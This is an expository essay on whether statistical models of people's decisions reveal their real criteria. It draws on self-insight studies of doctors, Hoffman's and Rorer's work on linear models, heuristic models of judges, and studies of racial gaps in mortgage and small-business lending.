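Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave a general explanation for such errors in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people do not observe the causes of their own choices. When asked why they made a choice, people look for a plausible cause, much as they would when explaining another person's choice. Their answer is right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

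In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

The shoppers clearly did not know what had caused their choices, but they may still have been right about their criteria. Position was a cause, like cloud cover in the admissions study, but no shopper would count it in favour of a pair of stockings. If a pair seemed better made because it was on the right, a shopper who said "I chose the best quality" would have stated her criterion correctly without knowing why that pair seemed best to her.

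The doctors' errors are more direct evidence, because a doctor could weigh family history and blood pressure. Several of Harries's findings fit what Nisbett and Wilson proposed. Doctors tended to overrate the same cues, including well-known risk factors for heart disease, which any doctor would consider plausible reasons to prescribe. Their stated policies for cholesterol also agreed with one another more than their estimated policies did, as one would expect if they drew partly on the same medical education.

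The doctors also stated a criterion that goes against the textbook. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, yet 19 of the 34 said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers. Some thought the drug was pointless while the patient smoked, others withheld it as pressure to give up, and others asked why they should help people who would not help themselves. Only 11 doctors' decisions showed a significant weight against prescribing to smokers. So the doctors seem to have overstated even a criterion that many colleagues would dispute, which a wish to sound respectable would not explain.

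In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000) had 30 doctors make prescribing decisions and let them choose which information to look at. What the doctors looked at resembled their ratings of importance, but not the weights estimated from their decisions. Doctors may therefore know fairly well what they pay attention to and assume that it affects their decisions in proportion to that attention. For example, a doctor who checks every patient's family history will remember checking it, but is less likely to notice that she would nearly always have decided the same way without it.

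Harries also takes seriously a second possible explanation for the result. Doctors may have an idea of how a good doctor would decide, and this may guide both what they look up and what they later call important. On either explanation, looking for a piece of information is weaker evidence that someone uses it to decide than it first seems. If the tutor always looks for a missing reference, that suggests she regards references as relevant, but her colleague still has to find out whether they ever change an offer.

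### Picking out one's own policy

Stating a policy in numbers is an unusual task, and people might know more about their policies than they can express that way. In 1989, Reilly and Doherty tested whether people could recognize their own policies, which is easier. Forty students rated jobs described by 19 cues. Their stated weights poorly matched the weights estimated from their ratings, with an average correlation of .20 for weights stated before the task and .44 for those stated after it. But when the researchers showed them everyone's estimated policies, the students identified their own much more often than expected by chance.

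The same thing happened in Reilly and Doherty (1992), *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, in which 77 students rated possible room-mates on six or twelve cues. Harries points out that recognition depends partly on how much the policies differ. It was best in the group whose members agreed least. In another group, stated weights matched estimated weights more closely, but recognition was worse, apparently because the students' policies were more alike.

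Harries repeated the test with the Plymouth doctors about ten months after their original decisions. Each doctor saw twelve bar charts of estimated weights, one of which was the doctor's own, and picked three that might be it. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. For the cholesterol decisions 17 of 30 doctors included their own chart, and for migraine 12 of 30 did. (Only one of eight did so for hormone replacement therapy, but eight is too few to say much.)

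This counts against the idea that people rely only on a theory they share with their colleagues. If every doctor had picked the three charts that looked most like standard medical practice, the success rate would still have averaged about a quarter. The doctors must have known something about how they differed from one another.

The evidence is weak that the doctors knew their weights accurately but could not express them, like the face in Polanyi's example that we can pick out of a crowd but not describe. The doctors also looked for their own *stated* ratings among their colleagues' and did no better, with 18 successes for cholesterol and 12 for migraine. Those who recognised their estimated weights had not stated their weights noticeably more accurately than those who failed to recognise them. And since stated and estimated weights correlated at about .66, a doctor could often have found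 the right chart by looking for the one closest to the weights she would have stated.

A doctor could also pick out her own chart by knowing one distinctive thing about herself. If she knows that she is unusually reluctant to treat smokers, she can look for a long negative bar and ignore the other twelve. So recognition is good evidence that people know some of what sets them apart, but it doesn't show that they know all their weights. Still, an interviewer who shows the tutor a chart of her policy may get a better answer than one who asks her to describe it without one.

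Work on learning without explicit rules suggests that people can explain some of what they learn this way, but not all of it. Harries describes an experiment by Mathews and colleagues in which people learned a task and then explained it to partners. The partners did better than chance and improved as the explanations got better, but they never did as well as the people who had taught them.

### When the weights disagree but the person may be right

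*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes these studies as comparing two models, one inferred statistically from the person's decisions and the other taken from the person's own description. Either model can be wrong, so a mismatch is evidence of poor self-knowledge only after the researcher has accounted for the ways the test could have produced it.

Some mismatch is inevitable because the estimated weights contain random error. For the cholesterol decisions, this error would probably reduce a perfect correlation to about .9. The actual correlation was .66, so random error explains some, but not most, of the gap.

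The rating scale might be at fault too. A cue weight summarises a pattern across many cases, and people are poor at judging the size of such patterns. They tend to miss correlations of .2 or .4 and call correlations of .6 or .8 small. A doctor could be fully aware of each of her 130 decisions and still be unable to say how much weight she gave each cue across them. But if doctors only had trouble choosing numbers, they should still have ranked the cues correctly. Harries compared the rankings and found average correlations of .59 for cholesterol and .64 for migraine, no higher than before. Cook and Stewart tried seven ways of asking for weights, including points, ratings and comparisons between pairs of cues, and the method made little difference.

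The task did make a difference in their study. When people judged graduate school applications from seven cues, the stated weights accounted for 49 to 58 percent of the variation and the fitted equations for 67 to 76 percent, a wider gap than with three cues. Schaefer (2003), in *Metacognition and Decision Making*, proposes a theory that predicts this kind of difference, in which people should have good insight when they reason analytically about a few uncorrelated cues and poor insight when they respond intuitively to many correlated ones. The room-mate study found the opposite on both counts, with a closer match for twelve cues than for six and for correlated cues than for uncorrelated ones.

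Harries has a simpler explanation that could cover both studies. People tend to spread their points fairly evenly across the cues and rarely give any cue zero. They will therefore appear insightful when they do use most of the cues about equally, and appear to lack insight when two or three cues dominate their decisions. A high score on the test may therefore depend more on the task than on the person.

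Correlated cues can also make the estimated weights misleading. This was not a serious problem in Plymouth, where no two cues correlated above .20, but it would be in real files. Hoffman gives an example where decisions correlate .40 with one cue and zero with another, and the two cues correlate .707 with each other. Regression gives the first cue a beta weight of .80 and the second a weight of −.57. He points out that the second cue would get this weight even if the person had never seen it.

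Suppose exam marks reflect ability and expensive schooling equally, and the tutor judges applicants by their essays, which reflect only ability. If her colleague's equation includes marks and school fees but not essays, fees will get a large negative weight, because subtracting them from the marks gives a better measure of ability. The tutor would correctly say that she ignores fees. Hoffman's relative weights would give fees a weight of zero, but would still attribute her decisions entirely to the marks rather than the essays.

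The range of the cases also matters. All the invented patients were between 30 and 60 years old, with cholesterol levels between 6.5 and 8.0. A doctor who would never give the drug to an 85-year-old might say that age was important to her, but those 130 cases could not have shown it. The researchers asked about the cases the doctors had just seen, but the doctors may have found it easier to recall how they decide in their own surgeries, where patients vary more.

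Finally, "important" is ambiguous. A doctor may call family history important because it raises a patient's risk, whether or not it affects her decision to prescribe. In a later study, Harries asked 36 other doctors to judge each patient's risk of heart disease and decide whether to prescribe the drug. The doctors agreed more about risk than about prescribing. They prescribed only to patients they considered at high risk, but some withheld the drug from some of these patients for other reasons, such as smoking. A doctor who answers a question about prescribing with what she knows about risk has misunderstood the question, but she may still know what criteria she uses to prescribe.

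The tutor's claim that the interview matters most is ambiguous in the same way. She might mean that she would refuse anyone who interviewed disastrously, whatever their marks. If only two applicants in five years have done that badly, her equation will give the interview very little weight. Her colleague could test this claim by showing her an invented file with top marks and a terrible interview. But if she means that the interview usually decides between applicants, the five years of files are a fair test, and they show that she is mistaken.

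## Why accurate prediction does not show how a person reasons

Suppose the colleague's equation predicts the tutor's ratings almost perfectly, including her ratings of new applicants. It is tempting to conclude that she does in her head what the equation does on paper, multiplying the mark and the interview score by fixed weights and adding the results. The reasoning would be:

1. The equation predicts her ratings accurately.
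2. An equation can do that only if it has the same form as the rule she uses.
3. Therefore she uses a weighted sum.

An equation can predict a person's ratings accurately without having the same form as the rule she applies, so its accuracy doesn't show how she reasons. Different rules can produce identical ratings, and many more can produce ratings too similar to tell apart in a few hundred files.

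### Two formulas with the same predictions

Hoffman pointed this out in the same 1960 paper that introduced relative weights. He imagined someone who judges cases from two cues, X and Y, and gave two formulas for the judgments, J:

J = X + Y

J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so the formulas agree whenever X + Y is not negative. If X is 3 and Y is 4, both give 7. Someone who calculated the squares and took the root would make the same judgments as someone who simply added X and Y, so we could not tell which method each person used, however many such cases we compared.

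Hoffman called an equation fitted to someone's judgments a "paramorphic representation", borrowing from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate and share a chemical formula, but their crystals have different structures. Aragonite can slowly turn into calcite, and mineralogists call the resulting calcite a paramorph of aragonite. Hoffman chose the term because an equation, like a chemical formula, can be accurate and useful without specifying the underlying structure. He thought a model could still serve its scientific purpose without resembling anything inside the person.

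That is a reasonable attitude to his two formulas. They describe different mental steps, but in both, X and Y count in favour, and a point of X counts as much as a point of Y. Someone who only wants to know which criteria the person applies does not need to choose between them.

Which rule a person uses matters more when two rules agree on most cases and differ on the rest. Hoffman's psychologist D claimed to read some personality scales in pairs, but a weighted sum matched D's ratings slightly better than an equation that included the pairs (.91 against .88). If D used the pairs, a high score on one scale would count only if its partner was high too, whereas in the sum it would always count. Those are different criteria, and a gap of .03 between two good fits is a poor basis for deciding which one D applied.

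### Eleven known rules

By the early 1970s, psychologists had spent a decade comparing weighted sums with more complicated equations, and the complicated ones had hardly ever predicted people's judgments better. In *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, Rorer suggested that people might really add up cues, or that the method might be unable to detect when they do something else. Nobody knows what rule a person is following, so Rorer and his colleagues replaced the person with a computer and gave it rules they had written.

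The computer used eleven rules to rate imaginary applicants to medical school on three cues, each scored from 0 to 3, which makes 64 possible applicants. Six of the rules represented types that psychologists had proposed, and the other five represented procedures that members of an admissions committee said they used. Rorer then analysed the ratings as if they had come from a person. The table shows how well the best weighted sum reproduced each rule's ratings, and how much adding squares and products of the cues improved the fit.

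| Rule (A, B and C are the three scores) | Weighted sum | With squares and products |
|---|---|---|
| A + 2B + 3C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A² + B² | .96 | 1.00 |
| (A + B)² | .96 | 1.00 |
| A × B | .88 | 1.00 |
| B² if A is 0 or 1, otherwise C | .71 | .93 |
| A lookup table with six entries | .85 | .88 |
| The lowest of the three scores | .75 | .94 |
| How many of the scores are 2 or 3 | .89 | .89 |
| High if there is a 3 and no 0, low if there is a 0 and no 3, otherwise middling | .85 | .85 |
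| Go by the first score that is 0 or 3; if there is none, go by the total | .81 | .81 |
| Go by the first score that is 0 or 3; if there is none, give a middling rating | .82 | .82 |

The product rule, A × B, involves no adding at all, yet a weighted sum correlated .88 with it. A little algebra shows why:

A × B = 1.5A + 1.5B − 2.25 + (A − 1.5)(B − 1.5)

Everything before the last term is a weighted sum, which accounts for 78 percent of the variation in the ratings. A weighted sum cannot express the last term, which is small for applicants with middling scores and large for those with extreme ones. For example, the weighted sum gives 2.25 both to an applicant who scores 3 and 0 and to one who scores 2 and 1, but the product rule gives the first 0 and the second 2. Under the computer's actual rule, an applicant with a zero on either score is rated zero, while the equation fitted to its ratings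 implies that a high score on the other can make up for it.

The committee members' rules differ in the same way. Rorer describes an applicant who scores very high on every cue but one, and very low on that one. The committee member who goes by the lowest score rejects this applicant, the one who counts strengths admits them, and the one who looks for a 3 without a 0 puts them in the middle. All the rules give much the same answer for applicants who are consistently strong or consistently weak.

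Rorer also added random error to the computer's ratings, so that two sets of ratings under the same rule correlated only .60. When the rule was A × B, a weighted sum fitted to the first set correlated .68 with the second. An equation of the wrong form can therefore predict a decision-maker better than the decision-maker's own earlier ratings do. Hoffman's correction for inconsistency raises the .68 to .88, which would hint that the equation was missing something, but a researcher would need a good estimate of the inconsistency to notice this.

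Weighted sums fail badly when one cue reverses the meaning of another. For example, investors are supposed to read heavy trading as a good sign in a rising market and a bad sign in a falling one. Rorer thought such rules were rare, since his institute had searched for more than ten years and found good examples only among stock-market indicators.

In the 1972 paper on random weights, Dawes gave three reasons why weighted sums fit people's decisions so easily. First, most cues that people use point in one direction whatever the other cues are, as when higher grades always help an applicant, and a weighted sum approximates almost any rule of that sort. Second, random error in the decisions shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, so their relative sizes stay the same. Third, error in the cues blurs sharp cut-offs. If a committee admits only applicants who pass two thresholds, but the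 recorded scores are imprecise, the best dividing line for predicting its decisions is a smooth curve that gets straighter as the error grows.

Dawes concluded that linear models are very useful for making decisions but "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit almost any data. His models with random weights also predicted well, so even if the tutor does add up her cues, accurate prediction alone does little to show how much each one counts.

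### Courts that may not weigh anything

Other psychologists argue that people often ask a few questions in order and stop at the first one that settles the matter, rather than weighing cues against one another. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, tested this idea on bail decisions in two English courts.

Her version is the matching heuristic. A researcher finds each cue's critical value, which is the value that most often goes with a punitive decision such as custody, and ranks the cues by how often cases with the critical value ended punitively. To predict the decision in a new case, the researcher checks the first few cues in order, using the number of cues that best fits the past decisions. The researcher predicts a punitive decision as soon as one of these cues has its critical value, and a lenient decision if none does.

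In both courts, this rule predicted the decisions better than a model that weighed all the relevant information, as due process would require. The cues at the top of the list were decisions that the police, the prosecution and an earlier bench had made about the defendant. Dhami described the courts as "passing the buck", and found that those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

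If the courts used the short rule, their criteria were very different from the ones a weighing model implies. In a weighing model, strong community ties can offset a serious charge. Under the short rule, a request from the prosecution may decide the outcome before anyone considers the defendant's ties, and few judges would defend the request alone as a ground for custody. But the only evidence for the short rule is that it fits the decisions better. The prosecution and the court could both have been responding to something about the defendant that nobody recorded.

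The psychologist Arndt Bröder also objected that Dhami and Ayton had compared the models unfairly in their earlier study, because they chose the best number of cues for the matching heuristic but made the weighing model use all of them. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, removed that advantage. They used 639 files from two traffic judges in Israel and tried to predict whether each punishment was above or below the median. They repeatedly fitted both kinds of model to a random half of the cases and tested them on the other half.

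The short rule was right about 61 percent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time, and the weighted sum did no better by any significant margin. However, the short rule used fewer than two cues on average and the weighted sum used between six and nine. A reader who wanted to know how many considerations these judges take into account would get completely different answers from two equally accurate models. (Neither model fits well enough to be a good description of the judges, who both declined to discuss how they decide.)

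### When many models are equally accurate

Different models can predict the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his example of two statisticians who fit different models to the same data and end up with "different pictures of nature's mechanism". The problem is easier to see now that researchers often let a computer search through a huge number of possible models. For some types of model, a computer can list every version that comes close to the best accuracy.

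Equally accurate models of the same data often use completely different cues, as Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*. They modeled 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, about whether to release defendants without a cash payment. They used small decision trees, which make a prediction through a short series of yes-or-no questions. The number of trees with nearly the best accuracy ranged from 7 for one magistrate to 1,188 for another.

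Someone who fitted a single tree to a magistrate's decisions might therefore report that the magistrate goes by age, without knowing whether a tree with a different cue would be about as accurate. To avoid this, Manchanda and colleagues averaged each cue's importance over many models. Age was among the important cues for all 21 magistrates, and the number of previous warrants was among them for 19. Averaging protects against relying on one arbitrary model, but it cannot show which cues a particular magistrate uses. If half of the good models used age and half used past felonies, both cues would appear moderately important even if the magistrate used only one.

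They also report that small trees captured at least 85 percent of the decisions of 17 magistrates, and conclude that magistrates generally behave like algorithms. This figure overstates how predictable the decisions were, because it excludes every decision that none of a magistrate's good trees could predict, about 18 percent of the total. When they read the records for 100 of the excluded cases, they found errors in the forms, charges from other counties and details that had come up only at the hearing, such as how violent an assault was. They treated all of these as noise. But a magistrate who refuses release because an assault was especially violent is applying a criterion, so some of the excluded cases are among the most informative about what criteria magistrates apply.

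Neural networks have the same problem. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares networks that differ only in random features of their training, such as the initial values of their weights. Networks with similar accuracy could have noticeably different attribution maps, which show how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Different methods can also produce different maps for the same network. Someone who trains one network on a person's decisions and inspects it with one method therefore sees only one of many possible explanations.

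Centaur, the largest model of human decisions so far, is a language model that Binz and colleagues trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted those choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. Any serious theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could have learned to predict people with such memories just as readily, so its success is little evidence that it works as human minds do.

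Dawes made a similar complaint about linear models, but they fit easily because most sensible rules are roughly additive, whereas Centaur does because it has 70 billion adjustable numbers. Centaur's accuracy is still useful to psychologists because it indicates how much of people's behaviour a good theory should be able to predict.

### Right about the cues, wrong about the combination

Someone who wants to know a person's criteria could reply that a model may be wrong about how the person combines the cues and still be right about which cues matter. In Rorer's simulation, the weighted sum fitted to A × B gave equal weight to A and B and none to C, and A and B were exactly the cues the computer used.

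People's own accounts offer some support for the reply. *Simply criminal* tested how burglars judge whether a house is occupied. The matching heuristic predicted their judgments better than a weighted sum did, and the most important cue in the burglars' models was whether a vehicle was outside. Most burglars correctly named the top cue in their own model. Their answers to open questions also matched their models better than their numerical ratings did. So people can know what they mainly look for, and researchers can find it with a simple model, even if neither the person's account nor the model fully describes the decision.

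The reply works best when one or two cues dominate and each always affects the judgment in the same direction. It is less reliable for rules with several steps. Rorer's rule, for example, rates an applicant B² if A is 0 or 1, and C otherwise. A determines which of the other cues counts for every applicant, and C alone determines the rating of half of them. The weighted sum identifies all three cues but greatly understates the importance of A and C, attributing 36 percent of the variation to B, 10 percent to A and 4 percent to C.

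A model that combines factors in the wrong way can also misidentify the criterion a person applies. One of the Israeli traffic judges heavily punished 89 percent of Arab defendants who failed to appear in court, compared with between 45 and 49 percent of Arab defendants who appeared and of Jewish defendants whether they appeared or not. A model with one weight for ethnicity and another for absence would imply that the judge was a little harsher on all Arab defendants, including those who came to court. The files suggest that the judge was much harsher only on Arab defendants who failed to appear, although there were only about 28 defendants in that group.

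*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) examines what goes wrong when researchers assume that preferences are linear. The paper itself assumes only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. Many rules that satisfy this condition are not weighted sums. Suppose a reviewer prefers a paper that scores 1 on soundness and 2 on contribution to one that scores 2 on soundness and 1 on contribution. If the reviewer uses a weighted sum, contribution must have the larger weight, so the reviewer must also prefer a paper with scores of 2 and 3 to one with 3 and 2. A real reviewer might instead prefer the second paper, because they care most about contribution when a paper is weak and most about soundness when it is strong.

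Kitch and Shah build on conflicts of this kind to prove that some preferences cannot be fully reproduced by weighted sums, or even by equations that transform each cue and add products of cues. The best such equation still has an error that no amount of data will remove. They say this error is as bad as that of random guessing "up to a constant factor", but the constant could be small, so the error may be lower than guessing would produce. The proof also concerns the worst possible preferences, while Rorer chose rules that people might plausibly use.

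They also prove that a linear model can get the order of importance backwards when some kinds of case are much more common than others. Suppose the tutor adds six points to an applicant's rating for passing the exam, nothing more for a higher mark, and up to three points for the interview. The exam can make twice as much difference as the interview. But if nearly every applicant has passed, the exam marks in her files will have almost no relation to her ratings, and a linear model will rank the interview first.

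Their alternative can fit any rule in which a better score never makes an option worse, but it departs from a weighted sum only as far as the data justify. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, it reduced the error in the estimated preferences by as much as 69 percent compared with linear regression. But this error was small compared with the random variation in the ratings, so the method predicted individual ratings only modestly better. A researcher who looked only at predictive accuracy would have had little reason to abandon the linear model, even though it described the guests' preferences considerably less well.

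They also applied the method to reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and found that, for reviewers as a group, a paper's contribution score predicted its overall score far better than its soundness or presentation score did. But individual reviewers combined the three scores so differently that, in a simplified model of the process, nearly 16 percent of decisions would have changed if everyone had used the group's rule. A model fitted to many people's decisions can therefore be accurate on average even if none of them follows the rule it describes.

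It is still uncertain how common non-linear rules are. Kitch and Shah cite interviews by Keswani and colleagues about who should get priority for a kidney transplant, in which 10 of 20 participants described using thresholds or other non-linear rules. But these are only the rules participants said they used, and Hoffman's psychologist also described a more complicated rule than was needed to account for the ratings.

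### Evidence that can separate rival rules

The most direct way to tell rival rules apart is to choose cases for which they predict different decisions, such as the invented file with top marks and a terrible interview. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, compared several sensible rules for choosing between two options and found that they gave different answers in 8 to 30 percent of the cases examined. Most of a random sample of files is therefore useless for this purpose, and a researcher learns more from a few dozen well-chosen cases.

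Leiser and Schatzberg describe laboratory studies in which participants first learn a task with feedback, then judge new cases on which a weighing rule and a rule called take-the-best give different answers. Someone using take-the-best chooses between two options by the most valid cue that distinguishes them and ignores the other cues. Lee and Cummins found that people used different strategies, which is one reason to fit a model to each person and not only to the group. Cases chosen because the rules disagree on them can be as unrealistic as other invented cases, and no case can separate rules that always agree, like Hoffman's two formulas.

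To show how a person reasons, a researcher needs evidence about how the person reaches a decision as well as what they decide. Such evidence can reveal differences that don't appear in the results. For example, *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports that features of how people and AI agents did a task reliably distinguished them even when they performed equally well.

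One option is to have people think aloud, saying whatever passes through their minds while they decide. This gives them less opportunity to construct a plausible explanation afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson argued people do, but they still cannot report what they don't notice. The Harris County magistrates' written reasons are a rougher record of the same sort. On one form, a magistrate noted that the defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. No analysis of the county's data could have found this reason, because the data did not include it.

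Researchers can also learn from the order in which people look for information, by hiding each cue until the person asks for it and recording what they open and when they stop. Someone using take-the-best should stop at the first cue that separates the options, but Hogarth and Karelaia report that people often keep looking. This is evidence against take-the-best as a description of how people search, but weaker evidence about how they decide, because the Plymouth doctors also looked up information that made little difference to their prescriptions. Failing to look is more conclusive. If the tutor never opens the references, their contents cannot be among her criteria, however well they predict her offers.

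Response times provide another test. If the tutor works through a list of questions, she should decide quickly when the first one settles the matter and more slowly when she needs the third. If she weighs everything together, she should be slowest on the close calls. Bergert and Nosofsky's response-time results suggested that people who had practised a task extensively had learned to treat certain combinations of features as single cues, which they then checked one after another. An experienced tutor might likewise recognise "brilliant but erratic" at a glance as a single cue, while her colleague's equation has separate terms for the high mark and the low reference.

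## How a model can credit the wrong factor: evidence from lending and hiring

Even an equation of the right form can credit the wrong cue. In the earlier example, the colleague's equation for exam marks and school fees gave fees a large negative weight, although the tutor ignored them and judged applicants by their essays. In the figures from Hoffman behind that example, the decisions correlate .400 with marks and 0 with fees, and the two cues correlate .707 with each other. The beta weights must then satisfy two conditions:

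β₁ + .707β₂ = .400

.707β₁ + β₂ = 0

Each cue's correlation with the decisions, shown on the right, equals the cue's own weight plus .707 times the other cue's weight. The second condition gives β₂ = −.707β₁. Substituting this into the first gives β₁(1 − .5) = .400, so β₁ is .800 and β₂ is −.566.

Statisticians call a cue like fees a suppressor, because subtracting it removes a part of the marks that is unrelated to the decisions. Marks alone account for 16 percent of the variation in decisions, and marks and fees together account for 32 percent. This improvement will hold up on new files of the same kind, so testing the equation on cases that were set aside will not expose the mistake.

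Hoffman's remedy was the relative weight, βr/R². For marks it is .800 × .400 / .320 = 1, and for fees it is −.566 × 0 / .320 = 0. The zero is correct if the tutor ignores fees. But suppose a second tutor deliberately discounts high marks from expensive schools, using weights of .800 for marks and −.566 for fees. Her decisions can have exactly the same correlations with marks and fees as the first tutor's, so the relative weight of fees is still zero even though they are one of her criteria.

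Hoffman worked through only this extreme case, where one correlation is exactly zero. If the decisions correlated .10 with fees and nothing else changed, the relative weights would be 1.16 for marks and −.16 for fees, and a share of minus 16 percent has no obvious meaning.

Relative weights also depend on which cues go together in the files. In *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982), 14 people judged cases under three patterns of correlation between the cues. The correlations between cues and ratings shifted with the pattern, as did the standardised weights, but the raw weights (the change in the rating for each point on a cue) did not change significantly. That is a good reason to report raw weights, although 14 people are too few to rule out a modest change. But raw weights do not solve the problem with fees, whose weight would be misleading in any units. To tell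 the two tutors apart, a colleague would have to give them files that differ only in the fees.

### Proxies

Hoffman also considered someone who judges a pupil's intelligence from their school rating and ignores the father's IQ. The rating and the father's IQ are correlated, so the father's IQ will also correlate with the judgments. Hoffman showed that the father's IQ still gets zero weight if the school rating accounts for all of that correlation.

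This works only if the equation contains the school rating exactly as the person saw it. Suppose the person's judgments follow that rating perfectly, but the researcher's version of it contains random errors and correlates .8 with what the person saw. Suppose also that the father's IQ correlates .6 with the rating the person saw. Regression then gives the researcher's version a weight of .67 and the father's IQ a weight of .28, and Hoffman's formula attributes 24 percent of the predictable variation to the father's IQ, which the person ignored. The father's IQ has become a proxy, a cue that predicts the decision only because it correlates with something else that matters.

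Hoffman's raters saw exactly the numbers he analysed, so his study avoided this problem. Studies of real files seldom can. For instance, a mortgage lender may check an applicant's income and correct it after the first assessment, while the researcher has only one of the two figures.

Researchers can expose a proxy by measuring the suspected real cue better and fitting the equation again. If the proxy's weight falls, at least part of that weight belonged to the other cue. Researchers have used this method to study race in mortgage lending for more than thirty years.

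### The Boston mortgage study

American lenders report their mortgage decisions to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The reports showed that lenders across the country denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants (Boston Fed, 2020). Lenders objected that the reports left out credit histories, debts and loan size relative to property value, and that this information explained the difference.

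Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore collected the missing information for applications made in the Boston area in 1990. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues) found that the lenders were partly right. Minority applicants did on average have heavier debts, weaker credit histories and larger loans relative to the property. Overall, they were denied 2.7 times as often as white applicants. After accounting for these differences, they were still denied roughly 1.6 times as often as white applicants who looked the same on paper.

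Critics replied that the study still omitted important variables, used the wrong form of model, contained data errors and ignored racial differences in foreclosures. Browne answered these charges in detail in *Mortgage Lending in Boston?* and reported that race still affected the chance of getting a mortgage after changes to the analysis that met some of the strongest critics' concerns.

Other critics, including the economist Gary Becker, thought default rates would settle the matter. If lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, they reasoned, the minority applicants who got loans should default less often than white borrowers. Tootell, who co-wrote the study, replied that average default rates can mislead. Suppose a lender accepts white applicants with up to a 10 percent risk of default and Black applicants with up to 8 percent. If most of the accepted white applicants have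 a risk near 2 percent and most of the accepted Black applicants have one near 7 percent, the Black borrowers will default more often even though they faced the stricter limit.

### A decision-maker that cannot see race

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) re-examined the question using nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. By then, lenders ran most applications through automated underwriting systems, which recommend whether to approve a loan. The systems are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, and lenders can overrule them. The table gives the gaps in denial rates, in percentage points, as Bhutta and colleagues added information to the model.

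| What the model takes into account | Black–white gap | Hispanic–white gap |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity only | 9 | 3.1 |
| Also the automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Also credit score, debts, loan size, income, county, lender and other facts | 2 | 1 |

The comparable gap in the Boston study was about 8 points. Both studies had detailed information about applicants, so Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the fall to lenders complying better with the law.

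They then tested whether even the last 2 points reflected missing information by fitting a similar equation to the automated recommendations. Black applicants were 1.5 points less likely to get a favourable recommendation than white applicants with the same recorded characteristics. The systems cannot take race into account, so the gap must come from facts that the systems used and the researchers lacked, such as an applicant's savings. This is an unusually good test for omitted information because the researchers knew in advance that the correct weight for race was zero.

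The lenders' 2-point gap already accounts for the recommendation, so the result does not mean that missing facts explain 1.5 of those points. The automated systems showed almost no unexplained gap for Hispanic and Asian applicants, but lenders still denied Hispanic applicants 1 point more often, and Asian applicants 1.4 points more often, than comparable white applicants.

Bhutta and colleagues looked for a further explanation by comparing the 100 largest lenders. They called a lender strict if it denied white applicants more often than other lenders denied similar white applicants. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps, with correlations of .63 for Black applicants, .50 for Hispanic applicants and .65 for Asian applicants. The least strict lenders had gaps close to zero. In a smaller group of lenders whose loans the researchers could follow, the strict ones also had fewer late payments,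 even among borrowers who looked alike on paper. Bhutta and colleagues infer that strict lenders set a higher standard for something the data don't record, and that minority applicants meet it less often.

Those correlations could also arise if every lender discriminated in the same proportion, because strict lenders would still have larger gaps. A lender that denies 2 percent of white applicants and 3 percent of comparable Black applicants has a gap of 1 point, while one that denies 10 percent and 15 percent has a gap of 5 points. The automated systems therefore give firmer evidence than the comparison of lenders that some information is missing.

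*Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination* compares lending decisions at different times of the month. Loan officers have monthly quotas, which leave them less room for subjective judgment at the end of the month. The applicants' characteristics stay the same throughout, so if the racial gap changes as the deadline approaches, missing facts about the applicants cannot explain the change. Over 25 years of lending, officers' subjectivity contributed at least half of the unexplained gap between Black and white applicants. Bhutta and colleagues put that gap at 7 points before accounting for credit scores. Half of that is 3.5 points, which is more than the whole gap they found in 2018 and 2019. The difference in years may explain part of the disagreement. The test would fail if officers left certain kinds of application until the end of the month for reasons nobody recorded.

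### What loan officers know

A model that includes race but lacks other cues may give race too much weight. Missing information can also leave decisions unexplained, and a researcher may then mistake a decision-maker's use of that information for inconsistency.

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. All borrowers paid about the same interest rate, so the officers' main decision was how much to lend. The company assigned applications to officers at random, and Liu had all the coded information that the officers saw, which came to 205 variables after he split up the categories. For each of 28 officers, he trained a separate model made up of decision trees, which can pick up rules that a weighted sum misses.

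The officers also had information that no model received. They saw photographs of the borrower and the business, and in about half of cases they telephoned the borrower, a relative or a colleague. Liu used the difference between the loan an officer approved and the loan the officer's model predicted as a measure of this extra information. Such differences could also come from moods and lapses, so he checked whether they predicted repayment, and they did. Loans at the 75th percentile of this difference earned a profit rate about 1.5 percentage points higher than loans at the 25th. Like a positive C in the lens model equation, this is evidence that the officers had useful information that the model lacked.

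But a model can also credit a recorded cue with the influence of unrecorded information, as Liu acknowledges. Officers often phoned when they saw something odd, such as a sudden fall in cash flow. Suppose an officer does not penalize the fall itself, but cuts the loan if the explanation on the phone is poor. If poor explanations are common, a model of her decisions will give falls in cash flow a large negative weight and will not include the phone call.

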